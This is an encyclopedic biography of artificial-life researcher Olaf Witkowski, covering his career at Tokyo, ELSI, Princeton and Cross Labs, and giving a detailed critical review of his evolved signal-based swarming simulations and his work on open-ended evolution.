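# Olaf Witkowski: Career and Research in Artificial Life

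## Training and research posts before Cross Labs

Olaf Witkowski, a researcher in artificial life, trained as an engineer in Belgium and earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Tokyo in 2014. He later became director of research at Cross Labs, an AI research institute in Kyoto. Most of his work uses computer simulations to study how cooperation, communication and cognition arise among simple creatures.

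### Artificial life and some of its terms

Artificial life (ALife) is the study of life "as it could be". While biologists study the organisms that happened to evolve on Earth, ALife researchers build systems with some of the properties of living things, such as self-repair or reproduction, and observe how they behave. Witkowski explained in July 2023 on *Simulating Evolution*, a podcast episode from the American investment firm Lux Capital, that most of these systems are built in software, but some researchers use chemistry or electronics.

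A standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It is a grid of squares, each either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares turn off or stay off. These rules contain nothing about movement, yet some small patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid while cycling through a few shapes.

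Witkowski is interested in patterns that keep themselves going, and he does not think a square in the Game of Life is alive just because Conway used that word for it. In his account, self-sustaining patterns come first, then selection among them, and eventually patterns with enough memory to model and predict their surroundings. Other systems get further than the Game of Life. In Tierra, a program that Tom Ray wrote in the 1990s, pieces of self-copying code compete for the computer's resources. Bert Chan's Lenia makes Conway's grid smooth in space and time, and Chan found more than a hundred lasting patterns in it. Samuel Arbesman, Lux Capital's scientist in residence, cautioned on the same podcast that people see life in almost anything that moves. He said most ALife systems are toy models for isolating one feature of life, so "is it alive?" may be the wrong question to ask of them, and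 Witkowski agreed.

An agent is anything, simulated or real, that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium or a delivery robot. A glider is arguably about the simplest case. Only the ring of squares around it affects what it does next, and Witkowski calls that ring its sensorium. Patterns of this kind can correct small disturbances at best, and a large disturbance destroys them. Witkowski said that one can point at a glider on a screen, but it is surprisingly hard to define mathematically what makes it a single thing.

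On the podcast, Witkowski said that AI tries to model human intelligence with whatever method currently works best, while ALife covers every kind of intelligence and every material that might support one. This is a narrow account of AI, since plenty of AI research, such as work on protein structure, has no human ability to copy. His other contrast is more convincing. Engineers usually train an AI system towards a fixed objective, and its progress levels off as it gets there. Many ALife researchers want open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms without settling on a final solution.

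Neuroevolution belongs to both fields. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them determine what it does. Researchers usually train one by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. In neuroevolution, they instead test each network in a population on a task, keep the better ones, copy them with small random changes and repeat the process for many generations. This can be slow because every network needs its own test. But it requires only a score, not a correct answer, so it suits a simulated creature whose only measure of success is whether it finds food.

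AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It is difficult because a system can score very well on the measure its designers chose and still miss what they wanted. Alignment appears late in Witkowski's work and has little to do with his early research posts.

### From languages to a doctorate

Witkowski told Lux Capital that he came to artificial life (ALife) through languages. He learned many of them as a child, and this was his main hobby. He began to wonder how languages had become so complex, and tried to program a conversation partner modeled on ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' words back into questions. He compared the project to a child wanting to build a friend. He found it very difficult to produce anything natural with hand-written rules. He kept wondering what all languages must have in common, and which features of communication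 would reappear if one reran the history of life or simulated another universe. He then met ALife researchers who were asking similar questions about minds.

This recollection was told decades later to a general audience, so it may have been tidied up. But it fits the later research on how creatures that start without signals come to use them.

Witkowski's first degree was in engineering. According to an undated talk notice from the University of Cape Town, he graduated from the University of Louvain (UCL) in Belgium in 2008 with an "MSc in Civil Engineer". In Belgium, *ingénieur civil* is the title of a university-trained engineer in any branch, including computing and electronics, and "civil" originally distinguished these engineers from military ones. The degree may therefore not have involved construction, and he next worked in software.

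He co-founded the Belgian start-up Commentag and was its chief research officer. He designed its semantic search engine for Twitter, which looked for posts by meaning as well as by wording. The Cape Town notice describes it as the first such engine, but speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this is best read as a founder's claim. A company with the same name still exists. Companyweb's *Information about Commentag* gives its founding date as 19 March 2008, while Signumi's *COMMENTAG* gives 27 March 2008. Neither directory names Witkowski, but the name, country and period all match. If this is his firm, it began in the year he graduated. By 2024 the company was a computer consultancy in Uccle, Brussels, with the equivalent of half a full-time employee.

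He moved to the University of Tokyo for his doctorate, which he finished in 2014. His supervisor was Takashi Ikegami, a professor whose work covers complex systems and artificial life in both art and science, according to IEEE.tv's *Takashi Ikegami*. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, gives the subject of the doctorate as "neuroevolution learning and collective intelligence". Better Societies' *Olaf Witkowski*, a speaker page from the organisers of an AI safety course, lists it as emergent communication, in which signals acquire a use without anyone designing them. The two descriptions are compatible, since his simulated agents evolved to swarm by exchanging signals.

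After his doctorate, Witkowski worked simultaneously as a researcher at the Tokyo company MTI Ltd and as a postdoctoral research fellow at the University of Tokyo. During this time he presented the swarm research in Cape Town, with attention to its engineering uses. Controlling every machine from one centre takes a lot of resources in space exploration or with microscopic robots, and machines that coordinate by exchanging simple signals could work without central control. He hoped eventually to build such swarms out of real robots. The notice for the talk also lists the origins of life among his research goals, and his next post was at an institute devoted to that subject.

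### The Earth-Life Science Institute

The Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) opened in 2012 at the Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech). The Japanese government funded it through a large grant from its programme for internationally leading research centres. According to Asia Research News' *Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI), Tokyo Institute of Technology*, its researchers ask how the Earth formed in the solar system, how life began on it, and how both came to be as they are now. The central puzzle, according to the institute's prospectus (ELSI, 2023), is that non-living matter has turned into life at least once, more than 3.8 billion years ago, without human involvement.

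A computer scientist is a less obvious recruit for ELSI than a geochemist, but the views of its co-founder Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, partly explain the choice. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Report for the Academic Year 2017–2018*, Hut reasons that the earliest living cell had to tell food from non-food in order to grow and multiply. He considers telling things apart and acting on the difference an elementary form of choice, and concludes that life and cognition began together, so studying one means studying the other. This argument depends on a broad use of the word "cognition", since a sieve also separates one thing from another. A defender of Hut would presumably reply that a cell, unlike a sieve, has a stake in the result. Witkowski explored a similar idea in *Cognition and Learning: A Primary Determinant and Seed of Life*, a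 paper he contributed with Stuart Bartlett and Donato Giovannelli to a 2017 origins-of-life conference in San Diego. The title goes further than Hut's argument, because calling cognition a "seed" of life implies that it came first.

Witkowski came to ELSI as a postdoctoral fellow of the ELSI Origins Network (EON), which brought together researchers on the origins of life. In August 2015, EON held a three-day workshop in Tokyo where about 40 scholars looked for common ground, identified key questions and suggested a roadmap for the network. Witkowski's publication list at PhilPeople includes the workshop's report, *A Strategy for Origins of Life Research*, so his involvement with EON goes back at least to the workshop.

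The same list includes *Hidden Concepts in the History of Origins-of-Life Studies*, a 2019 review he co-wrote. Intended as a guide for researchers and students from different disciplines, it combines a selective history of the subject with summaries of its philosophical disputes. One dispute is about what life is and how to study its origin without an agreed definition. A chemist who takes life to be a self-sustaining chemical system capable of evolution, for example, will look for certain molecules and will not count anything in a computer, however lifelike. In the Lux Capital interview, Witkowski objected to such definitions because they tie life to one material. He would start from properties, such as self-maintenance or learning, and see what follows from them. That is the usual ALife position, though someone still has to choose the properties. He returned to the problem in 2023 as a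 co-author of *Emerging plurality of life*, which treats organisms from the laboratory, life on other planets and increasingly lifelike machines as parts of a single development.

It is unclear exactly when Witkowski left ELSI. Dated documents place him there from the academic year 2017–18 to February 2020, when he still listed it as an affiliation on a journal editorial. His PhilPeople profile lists him as a research scientist at ELSI and mentions an organisation he co-founded in 2021, so it was written or updated that year or later. An undated profile on the publisher Frontiers' website lists him as a senior researcher at ELSI. Such profiles often go out of date, so February 2020 is the last date with firm evidence.

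Tokyo Tech merged with Tokyo Medical and Dental University in October 2024 to form the Institute of Science Tokyo. ELSI lists the new university as its host in a recent official report.

### New York and Princeton

While he was at ELSI, Witkowski also worked with two American institutions, and Hut had a leading part in both. One was the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre founded in 1930, which has no students or teaching and is divided into schools of mathematics, natural science, history and social science. Hut heads its small Program in Interdisciplinary Studies, which began in 2002 because people in the four schools were not talking to each other enough. *The Program in Interdisciplinary Studies of the Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton* (Rassias and Witkowski, 2019) describes talks held in the Institute's bar twice a week in the early part of each semester. A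 speaker takes at most ten minutes to explain a major open problem from their own field, and twenty minutes of discussion follow. Hut and his visitors also held round-table lunches, open to anyone, where the main topic was cognition. PhilPeople lists Witkowski as a lead organiser of "IAS Cognition Lunches".

His formal status there was Visitor. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Olaf Witkowski* page lists seven terms, alternating between spring and fall. Dated publications account for three of them. He was a visitor for all of 2017–18, and an Institute booklet from September 2018 lists him for the first term of 2018–19. Seven alternating terms span at least four calendar years, so he must have made other visits before or after these. By October 2022, the Institute's *Faculty and Members 2022–2023* did not list him among the program's visitors.

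He is described as a "former Member" of the Institute on the Better Societies page and as a "Visiting Member" in the note at the end of his 2019 article with Rassias. The Institute distinguishes Members from Visitors. Its permanent faculty award fellowships to about two hundred Members each year, while the interdisciplinary program lists its guests as Visitors. Visitor is the correct term, since the Institute is the authority on its own appointments.

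YHouse was a nonprofit institute in Manhattan for research and public events on the nature of awareness. Its name combines "house" with the question "why?". Hut was one of the founders, and Witkowski was a founding member. Rassias and Witkowski describe it as a pilot experiment, a "virtual" institute that was very active for a couple of years from 2016. As Research Architect, Witkowski helped to "catalyze, develop and coordinate" its research across disciplines, according to his YHouse biography. His projects there included work on the origin of neurons, communication among artificial microbes, and a project titled "Sending Minds to the Stars". He also organised the institute's Consciousness Club.

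The people around Witkowski in these years influenced his publications. Yuko Ishihara, a philosopher from ELSI, visited Princeton in the same periods as he did. Ishihara was working on the *epoché*, a technique from phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience) in which one suspends one's usual judgements about the world to attend to how it appears. Witkowski's PhilPeople list includes a 2022 book chapter on formalising the epoché so that both scientists and philosophers can use it, and a 2019 article that criticises integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, from the standpoint of phenomenology. These are unusual subjects for someone with a doctorate in computer science, but ALife has long had ties to the study of subjective experience. On the Lux Capital podcast, Witkowski described three ways to study a glider: from outside the simulation, from a position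 within it, and as the glider itself.

By June 2019 Witkowski was also chief scientist at the Cross Research Institute, or Cross Labs, an industry post he held alongside his positions at ELSI and in Princeton. The February 2020 editorial *Artificial Life Next Generation Perspectives* (Witkowski, Ikegami and colleagues, 2020) lists four affiliations for him, with Cross Labs ahead of ELSI, the Institute for Advanced Study and the University of Tokyo.

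## Simulated swarms that evolve to signal

Swarming is coordinated group motion that arises from local interactions, with no leader. Starlings, herring and midges all swarm, and biologists have proposed several reasons, such as protection from predators or finding food more easily. Swarming evolved too slowly for anyone to repeat the process with live animals, so Witkowski simulated it. He wanted to know how little an agent needs to evolve swarming.

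He did this work with his doctoral supervisor, Takashi Ikegami, who has worked in artificial life for more than twenty years. Much of Ikegami's research is about the evolution of genetic codes and cooperation. According to his laboratory's website, he has more recently tried to build artificial life in the real world. His projects include an android called Alter3, biochemical experiments and very large flock simulations. The website lists Witkowski's doctorate under 2015, not 2014.

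### Boids

The best-known flock simulation has its rules written in by hand. Craig Reynolds devised it in 1986 and called its agents boids, short for "bird-oid objects". Each boid steers towards the centre of its neighbours (cohesion), matches their average heading (alignment) and moves away from any that are too close (separation). At each step, the program adds up the three effects:

change in velocity = *a* × (neighbours' centre − own position) + *b* × (neighbours' average velocity − own velocity) + *c* × (sum of pushes away from close neighbours)

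The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set the strength of each rule. A convincing flock appears even though nothing in the program describes one. Boids show that three local rules are enough for flocking, but not why any animal would come to follow them.

Reynolds (2026) has since used evolution himself, in *EvoFlock*, to set the 15 numbers that control a hand-written flock model. He scored each set of numbers on spacing, speed and avoiding obstacles. The flocks ended up aligned, although the score did not reward alignment. The model already contained an alignment rule, though, so evolution only had to set its strength, whereas Witkowski and Ikegami left such rules out.

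### The 2016 model

Witkowski and Ikegami published a first version of the study as a conference paper, *Emergence of Signal-Based Swarming* (2014), at that year's main artificial life meeting, held in New York. They published the full study, *Emergence of Swarming Behavior* (2016), in the journal PLOS ONE.

The model's world is a cube with sides of 600 units. It wraps around, so an agent that leaves through one face comes back through the opposite one. About 200 agents move through it at a fixed speed of one unit per step. The cube contains a food source, but the agents cannot detect it or see each other. Each agent emits a signal, a single number between 0 and 1, and has six sensors facing front, back, left, right, up and down. Each sensor adds up the signals that reach it from agents within 100 units, and closer agents count for more.

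A small neural network turns the six sensor values into three outputs. Two steer the agent, and the third sets the strength of its signal. Ten hidden units sit between the sensors and the outputs and are linked in both directions to ten "context" units, which give the agent a short memory. The agent's genotype is the list of strengths of the network's 290 connections.

A new agent has 2 units of energy. Moving uses 0.01 per step, and signalling at full strength uses another 0.001. Food supplies *r*/*d* per step, where *d* is the agent's distance from the food and *r* is a constant. An agent whose energy reaches 10 uses 8 units to copy itself, and the copy starts with 2. Each connection has a 5% chance of changing during copying, by at most 0.05 up or down. The copy appears at a random place, because the population exploded when offspring started next to their parents. Agents die when they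 run out of energy or reach an age of 5,000 steps. The food also moves every 5,000 steps, and the program adjusts how much energy agents use to live, which keeps the population between about 150 and 250.

Witkowski and Ikegami call this evolution asynchronous. Each agent reproduces as soon as it has enough energy, so parents and offspring live side by side, whereas most genetic algorithms test a whole generation and then replace it all at once. The program does not score agents for swarming or rank them.

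Anyone who rebuilds the model will have to guess at some details. The article's text gives a range of 0 to 1 for connection strengths, but its parameter table gives −1 to 1, and only the second range allows one unit to inhibit another. The energy formula, as printed, adds energy for signalling instead of subtracting it. This is presumably a mistake, since the text consistently describes signalling as using energy.

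### How agents reach food they cannot detect

The article gives no value for *r*. If it is 1, and we leave out the small amount of energy used for signalling, an agent 50 units from the food gains 0.02 units of energy per step and uses 0.01. It needs 800 steps to go from 2 units of energy to 10 and make a copy. An agent 400 units away gains only 0.0025 per step and starves in under 270 steps. Neither agent has any information about how far it is from the food, and an agent that passes close to the food by luck will usually drift away again.

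A mutation might make an agent turn sharply whenever it receives strong signals. Because its speed is fixed, it then moves in tight circles and stays near the other agents. If the group is far from the food, it starves, but if the group is close, its members gain energy and their copies inherit the tendency to stay near others. These copies start at random places, so the group grows only when other agents drift into range and stay. After many rounds of this, most surviving agents are close to the food, even though none of them ever detected it.

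Witkowski and Ikegami found that almost every swarming agent turned more when signals were stronger, while agents that did not swarm responded in many different ways. Swarming also seems to require fast turning, since it never evolved in trials with slower rotation. The article mentions this requirement only in passing.

### Results

In a typical run, the agents first moved at random. By around 200,000 steps they had formed loose clusters that kept changing shape, with some agents leaving at the edge and later returning. By 20 million steps they had packed into a compact ball around the food.

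Witkowski and Ikegami mainly compared runs in which agents could signal with runs in which they could not. Over ten runs of a million steps, they counted each agent's neighbours within 100 units. (If 200 agents were scattered at random, each would have about four.) The count rose steeply at around step 100,000 with signalling but stayed low without it. When the researchers switched signalling off partway through a run, the clusters broke up and re-formed only once it was on again. Swarming needed food in particular places to evolve, but not to continue. Existing clusters persisted when every agent received an equal share of food wherever it was, but clusters did not form in populations fed that way from the start.

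Signalling agents foraged much better than silenced ones. Between steps 100,000 and 200,000, the signalling agents' distance from the food fell to 50–300 units. The article is inconsistent about whether 50 was the average at its lowest or the distance of the best agents. Silenced agents stayed about 400 units away. Two random points in a cube of this size are on average about 397 units apart in a straight line, without wrapping around, so the silenced agents apparently did no better than chance.

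Counting neighbours is a crude measure of swarming, because a motionless crowd would score as well as a flock. The compact ball at the end of a run has many close neighbours and little coordinated travel. Witkowski and Ikegami therefore also used transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's past movement helps to predict another's next movement:

transfer from X to Y = uncertainty about Y given Y's past − uncertainty about Y given the pasts of both X and Y

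Transfer entropy from neighbours to an agent rose quickly with signalling and stayed low without it. Transfer entropy from single agents to their neighbours rose in short bursts, each from a different agent. The article interprets these bursts as a constant change of temporary leaders. This is plausible, but transfer entropy measures how much one agent helps to predict another. An agent can do this without influencing the other, for example if both respond to a third.

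### What the signals do

Signals are the only thing these agents can sense, so agents in the silent runs have no information about their surroundings. The comparison therefore shows that agents need some information about their neighbours to swarm, but not that they need to communicate. Signal strength mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, and a fairly steady signal does little more than mark where an agent is. The article treats the strength of incoming signals as equivalent to the local density of agents. A better control would fix every signal at the same constant value. If swarming still evolved, the agents would be using the signals to locate each other rather than to communicate.

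Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, came close to running this test. Their agents have no signals and detect only what lies along nine lines of sight. The researchers evolved 300 of them among 400 patches of food, then put ten in a space with no food. The ten gathered, averaging about 17 units from their nearest neighbour, compared with about 36 when the researchers blocked their view of each other. Agents with less stored food gathered more tightly. A neighbour may be a useful sign that food is nearby, and the risk of crowding matters less to an agent that is close to starving.

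Signalling is therefore not necessary for swarming to evolve. But the newer model is not more minimal, because its agents can see food directly and can see how much food their neighbours have stored. Witkowski and Ikegami's agents can do neither.

Another objection is that models of how signalling originates assume part of what they set out to explain when they give agents a special channel for signals. Quinn made this criticism in an earlier paper, *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of small wheeled robots, repeats it and adds a related difficulty. Sending signals and responding to them are each useless without the other, so a population can remain silent even when communication would benefit everyone.

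The 2016 model avoids this difficulty by design. The function that produces an agent's signal can approach zero but never reach it, so every agent emits some signal from birth and only the response has to evolve. The claim in the article's title that agents "evolve collective motion based on signaling" is accurate, but signalling itself did not evolve from nothing.

The model is more informative about how signalling survives once it exists. A silent agent can respond to its neighbours' signals without the burden of producing its own. To test this, Witkowski and Ikegami set the signals of five agents to zero at the end of a training run. About 200,000 steps later, the silent agents' descendants had replaced the whole population, and swarming had stopped. Signalling evolved again after a delay that varied from run to run.

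Ordinary mutations did not cause this collapse. They change each connection only slightly, so signals weakened gradually, and groups whose signals became too weak did worse than others. The article calls this a limited case of group selection but does not analyse it in detail. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* cites an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots foraged among food and poison. Communication emerged quickly when the robots were related or when selection acted on whole colonies. In Witkowski and Ikegami's model, copies start at random places rather than beside their parents, which should make it harder for relatives to benefit each other. This makes the survival of signalling more interesting, and it deserved a proper analysis.

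Once most agents could swarm, selection seemed to weaken. Genetic diversity fell for about the first million steps and then slowly rose. Witkowski and Ikegami attribute the rise to genetic drift, random change in genes that make little difference to survival. In their view, swarming protects agents from selection because an agent in a group near the food does well even with a mediocre network. The timing fits this explanation, but comparing diversity with that of a population that reproduced at random would test it more directly.

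### Animals, robots and other evolved swarms

Witkowski and Ikegami write that they did not intend a perfect imitation of animal swarms. Most animals that swarm can see or feel their neighbours, and many can detect food. They compare their agents' movement to that of *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that alternates between swimming forwards and turning on the spot. The similar paths are not evidence that the alga evolved its swimming for the same reason.

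The obstacles to building the robot swarms Witkowski hopes for are more practical. In the simulation, signals arrive instantly, nothing blocks them, and two agents can occupy the same place. Most of the engineering needed for real robots remains to be done.

Other simulations suggest that the form of a swarm depends heavily on the task. In *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents*, agents learned during their lifetimes and had no built-in rules for interacting. They formed strongly aligned swarms when food was far away, and cohesive but unaligned ones when it was near. The midge-like clusters in the 2016 model may therefore result as much from how food was arranged as from the agents' signals.

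Giardini, Hardy and daCunha (2026) cite the 2016 article in *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs* and examine what happens inside such networks. They ran 3,024 simulations of 100 agents under different limits on vision, turning and noise. In the more orderly groups, the hidden units had more complex activity, while the steering was closer to a simple proportional response to the input. This resembles the steering that Witkowski and Ikegami found in their swarming agents. But Giardini and colleagues reward agents directly for being close to their neighbours, so their work cannot explain why swarming would evolve.

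### Open-ended swarms

Most simulated evolution stops producing anything new once it finds a good solution. Witkowski and Ikegami (2019), in *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended?*, propose that swarms could avoid this, and name three sources of novelty. The first is communication, which lets agents combine their behaviour in ways no single agent could. The second is concurrency, in which parts of the system change at their own pace without a shared clock. The third is complexity, which covers larger populations and richer environments.

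All three share the idea of a bottleneck. In this version of the model, an agent can send only two numbers at a time and its network is small, so only some information gets through. Witkowski and Ikegami think such limits help select useful information and can keep a system from settling too early on one solution. They borrow the term "adjacent possible" from the biologist Stuart Kauffman for new forms one step away from what already exists.

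The paper applies these ideas to three sets of simulations, most of them published earlier. The first, the foraging model, illustrates communication and concurrency.

In the second, agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. At every step, an agent makes one choice that affects everyone around it, and the results determine its energy. Cooperators nearly die out during roughly the first 50,000 steps, until one group is large enough to survive. Cooperators then multiply quickly in clusters, and defectors invade. Some clusters survive because their cooperators run away from the invaders. Others collapse, and the cycle starts again. Cooperators move faster than defectors, but mostly within their clusters, which hardly move. Movement makes cooperation harder to establish than in a version where agents stay still,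 but more stable afterwards.

The third application concerns swarm size, and its result is the clearest of the three because it shows both when signalling helps and when it does not. Ikegami and colleagues had simulated ordinary boids in numbers from 2,048 to 524,288 at the same density, and the larger flocks behaved in more varied ways. Witkowski then worked with Aleksandr Drozd and others on large populations of signalling agents that could detect food, but only through heavy noise. Without noise, signalling made foraging slightly worse because the signals were distracting. Above a certain level of noise, signalling agents did better because moving as a group cancelled out individual errors.

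The evidence for concurrency is weaker, because none of the three applications compares the model with an otherwise identical one with a shared clock. *Asynchrony promotes polarized collective motion in attraction based models* (2017) makes such a comparison in a different model. Groups moving in a common direction always formed when agents updated their positions at different times, and never when they all updated at once. But that study varied when agents move, while the asynchrony in Witkowski and Ikegami's model mainly affects when they reproduce.

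Later work from Ikegami's group supports the claim about communication. In *Evolution of Collective AI* (2024), Takata, Tang, Tian and colleagues evolved agents one at a time to follow chemical traces, then put them together and let them signal with pheromones. The agents took on different roles, even though they had not evolved as a group.

Showing that any of this is open-ended is much harder. No finite run can prove that novelty will never stop, because a system that stops producing it one step later would look the same. A run can still provide some evidence if new kinds of behaviour keep appearing at a steady rate as it gets longer. The three applications do not show this. The foraging agents settle into a ball around the food. Their genotypes continue to diversify, which the paper takes as a sign of many distinct behaviours, but it also notes that only part of each network is used for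 flocking, so very different genotypes could produce the same behaviour. The cooperators and defectors tend to repeat a cycle. Large flocks differ from small ones, but the researchers increased the flock size themselves.

Witkowski and Ikegami acknowledge that they have no proof of open-endedness, and say that all existing work falls short of it. They are less careful elsewhere in the paper, where they count the new programming techniques that made large swarms possible as open-ended evolution, even though the programmers invented those techniques and the swarm did not.

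Sayama (2011) had already simulated moving particles that passed on, mutated and competed over their rules of motion, and reported that high mutation rates and a changing environment may keep evolution going. *Swarm Systems as a Platform for Open-Ended Evolutionary Dynamics* (2024) dates interest in the connection between swarms and open-ended evolution to the late 2000s and early 2010s. It recommends swarms with different kinds of agents, and warns against evolving them towards a fixed measure of success. The foraging model has no explicit measure of this kind, but its agents can survive only by staying near the food, which may be why they eventually stop doing anything new.

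## Cross Labs, teaching and the artificial life community

In 2019, Witkowski began leading research at Cross Labs, an AI company's new institute. Since then he has also spent much of his time on ALife organisations, including the field's main conference and its international society.

### The company and its institute

The company is Cross Compass, in Tokyo. According to Technology Decisions' *Epson, Cross Compass partner on AI* (2019), it dates from 2015 and has a strong reputation among manufacturers. It analyses customers' data with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, gives advice on AI, and develops algorithms. One of its products, Manufacturing-IX, is a programming environment for factories whose staff know little about AI. The printer maker Epson bought shares in Cross Compass in 2019. The article came from Epson's Australian branch, so the claim about Cross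 Compass's reputation comes from a new shareholder.

Cross Compass set up Cross Labs in spring 2019. On its website, Cross Labs points to a shortage of workers in industry and describes AI that improves products, raises productivity and assists staff. It also wants to find "the mathematical bases of all intelligent processes", in nature and in machines, and eventually to help build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Factories can reduce faulty parts without a theory of all intelligence, so much of this research could benefit Cross Compass only in the long run, if at all.

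Cross Compass created Cross Labs, and Witkowski was one of the people who set it up and led its research from the start. Accounts of the founding differ but are compatible. Cross Labs credits the company, while Witkowski wrote "We founded this research institute" in a September 2019 election statement for the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL, 2019). Sony CSL, Sony's computer science laboratories, calls him the "founding director" in an undated event biography. That title fits his role in setting up the institute, but he did not start it independently of Cross Compass.

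The 2019 statement lists Witkowski as "a Director of Scientific Affairs and Chief Scientist" and places the institute in Tokyo. Later biographies list him as director of research and place the institute in Kyoto. PhilPeople also lists him as an executive officer of the company Cross Compass.

The institute's website profiles two colleagues. Antoine Pasquali, the research advisor, was also Cross Compass's chief technology officer and sat on its board. His background is in deep learning, cognitive neuroscience and robots that learn in stages, as children do. Nicholas Guttenberg, a research associate, is a physicist who had studied how patterns emerge in turbulent flows, granular materials and swarms. At Cross Labs he worked on AI systems made of several interacting learners, and he was particularly interested in symmetries, which are changes that make no difference to the answer. For example,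 the order in which identical particles are listed should not affect a network's prediction of how they will move, and a network with this symmetry built in has less to learn.

Guttenberg also had a post at ELSI, where Witkowski still worked, and took part in a collaboration between Cross Compass and GoodAI, in the Czech Republic. Cross Labs lists GoodAI among its partners, along with the University of Tokyo, the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Hokkaido University, Monash University and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. Its home page, *Radically Reimagining the Future of Intelligence*, has a slightly different list of six, made up of four universities and two research centres at those universities. Witkowski and Guttenberg already had posts at some of these places, so the partnerships may have grown out of those jobs.

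The home page divides the institute's research into machine, human, brain, life, complex and social intelligence. ALife and open-ended evolution come under "life", and swarms come under "social". The divisions are loose, since vision appears under both "machine" and "brain". The programme is very broad for an institute whose home page profiles a team of three.

### Talks and teaching

Witkowski was the lead organiser of Cross Roads, a wide-ranging series of talks that the institute ran in Tokyo and online. In one talk, the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai proposed that a core function of consciousness is to represent events that may be unrelated to what the senses are currently receiving. Imagining tomorrow's meeting would be an example. Joel Lehman, an AI researcher, discussed what happens as more of human life passes through machine learning systems that are economically efficient but cannot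 understand or care about anyone. Care later became central to Witkowski's own theory of intelligence.

Cross Labs aimed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the AI researcher Julian Togelius argued that nobody knows what the term means, because nobody has ever seen general intelligence in a natural or an artificial mind. This is a serious difficulty for an institute that hopes to reach AGI by studying natural minds. If human intelligence is a collection of particular skills, it is not a model of general intelligence that the institute can copy. Cross Labs could reply that principles common to many kinds of mind would still be useful, even if none of those minds is general.

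Witkowski also taught at the University of Tokyo from September 2019 or earlier until at least 2021. His PhilPeople profile and Sony CSL biography, both dating from 2021 or later, list him as a lecturer, and PhilPeople gives his post as lecturer in information sciences at the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. The organisers' list for a 2025 conference gives only his Cross Labs post, but such lists often leave out part-time teaching.

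Cross Labs later began teaching too, and by December 2025 it had run the Cross Labs ALife Summer School, according to ALIFE 2025 (2025), the account of that year's main ALife conference. People in the field had wanted such a school since at least 2019, when Stefano Nichele, another candidate in the society's election that year, promised to restart its annual summer school.

### From Tokyo to Kyoto

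Witkowski was a programme co-chair of the 2018 ALIFE conference, the field's main annual meeting, held in Tokyo under the title "Beyond AI". In his election statement a year later, he said the community should stay "scruffy", a word he took from Inman Harvey's keynote at the conference. He did not want ALife to split into separate groups that no longer talked to each other.

Hybrid Life, a programme of special sessions at the ALIFE conferences, was one way of preventing this. Witkowski co-organised it. It has three themes, and each connects ALife to neighbouring fields:

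- **Theories of systems** are about what makes something an agent or an individual in the first place, whatever its material. The difficulty of defining a glider in the Game of Life mathematically is a problem of this kind.
- **Augmentation** combines living and artificial parts in one system. In his own 2019 election statement, Nichele described a project that fits this theme, in which neurons grown in a dish control a robot.
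- **Interaction** concerns living and artificial systems that remain separate but affect each other. Sebastian Risi, also a candidate that year, was working on a project about robots and natural plants that live in symbiosis.

Augmentation and interaction can be hard to tell apart. A person with a brain implant could count as one augmented system or as a person interacting with a machine, depending on where the person is taken to end. The first theme matters to the other two because a theory of what makes something an individual would help to settle such cases. Witkowski has kept up his interest in them. The *ALIFE2026 Program* (2026) lists him as a co-organiser of a hands-on tutorial at that August's conference in Waterloo, Canada, on brain–computer interfaces, which let people control devices through their brain activity.

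According to PhilPeople, he co-founded ALife Japan in 2021. Mizuki Oka of the University of Tsukuba, who had written the editorial on the 2018 conference with him, gave a Cross Roads talk about creating a Japanese research society for ALife, where she wanted researchers to share information and promote the subject. This society is presumably ALife Japan, though Sony CSL and PhilPeople give only the organisation's name.

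The organisers of that year's international conference, ALIFE 2021, had planned to hold it in Prague in July, but moved it entirely online because of the pandemic. Witkowski edited the *Proceedings of the Artificial Life Conference 2021* with Jitka Čejková, Silvia Holler and Lisa Soros.

The conference returned to Japan in October 2025, with about five days of meetings in Kyoto and online. Witkowski was general chair, and the ALIFE 2025 website lists Alyssa Adams, his deputy at Cross Labs, as vice chair. The advisors were Ikegami and David Ha, head of the company Sakana AI, which also sponsored the event. MIT Press published the proceedings that December.

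The theme was "Ciphers of Life", and Khan's call for papers (2025) invited work on how life encodes information, creates internal languages and interacts with its surroundings in encrypted ways. The theme was close to Witkowski's earliest research. By his own account, his 2007 master's thesis was on "ethno-cryptography", used evolution and neural networks, and eventually led him to ALife. His doctoral research was also on signals.

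### The International Society for Artificial Life

The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) is a nonprofit that dates from May 2001, according to Manuel Baltieri's notice *Elected in the Board of Directors of ISAL* (2024). Its board manages the society, helps organise the ALIFE conferences and works with the journal *Artificial Life*. Members elect some directors, and the board appoints others. Charles Ofria, then its president, wrote in 2019 that the society had stayed small because membership was confusing and offered few incentives.

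Witkowski was one of 18 candidates for five seats in 2019. He wanted to rethink how the conferences accept papers, build links with neighbouring fields such as astrobiology and consciousness research, and work more closely with industry. His proposals for industry included joint grants, yearly open challenges and shared positions. He already had a shared position of sorts, working for Cross Compass while keeping his university affiliations. The sponsorship from Sakana AI in 2025 also fits this programme, though a single sponsorship is much less than the joint research he proposed.

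He must have won a seat in that election, because ISAL lists him among the directors re-elected in 2023. Adams and Baltieri joined the board in the same vote. The society announced the results in February 2024. In August 2025, ISAL (2025) described Witkowski as halfway through a four-year term. Baltieri's term runs from 1 November 2023 to 31 October 2027, so Witkowski's should end then too.

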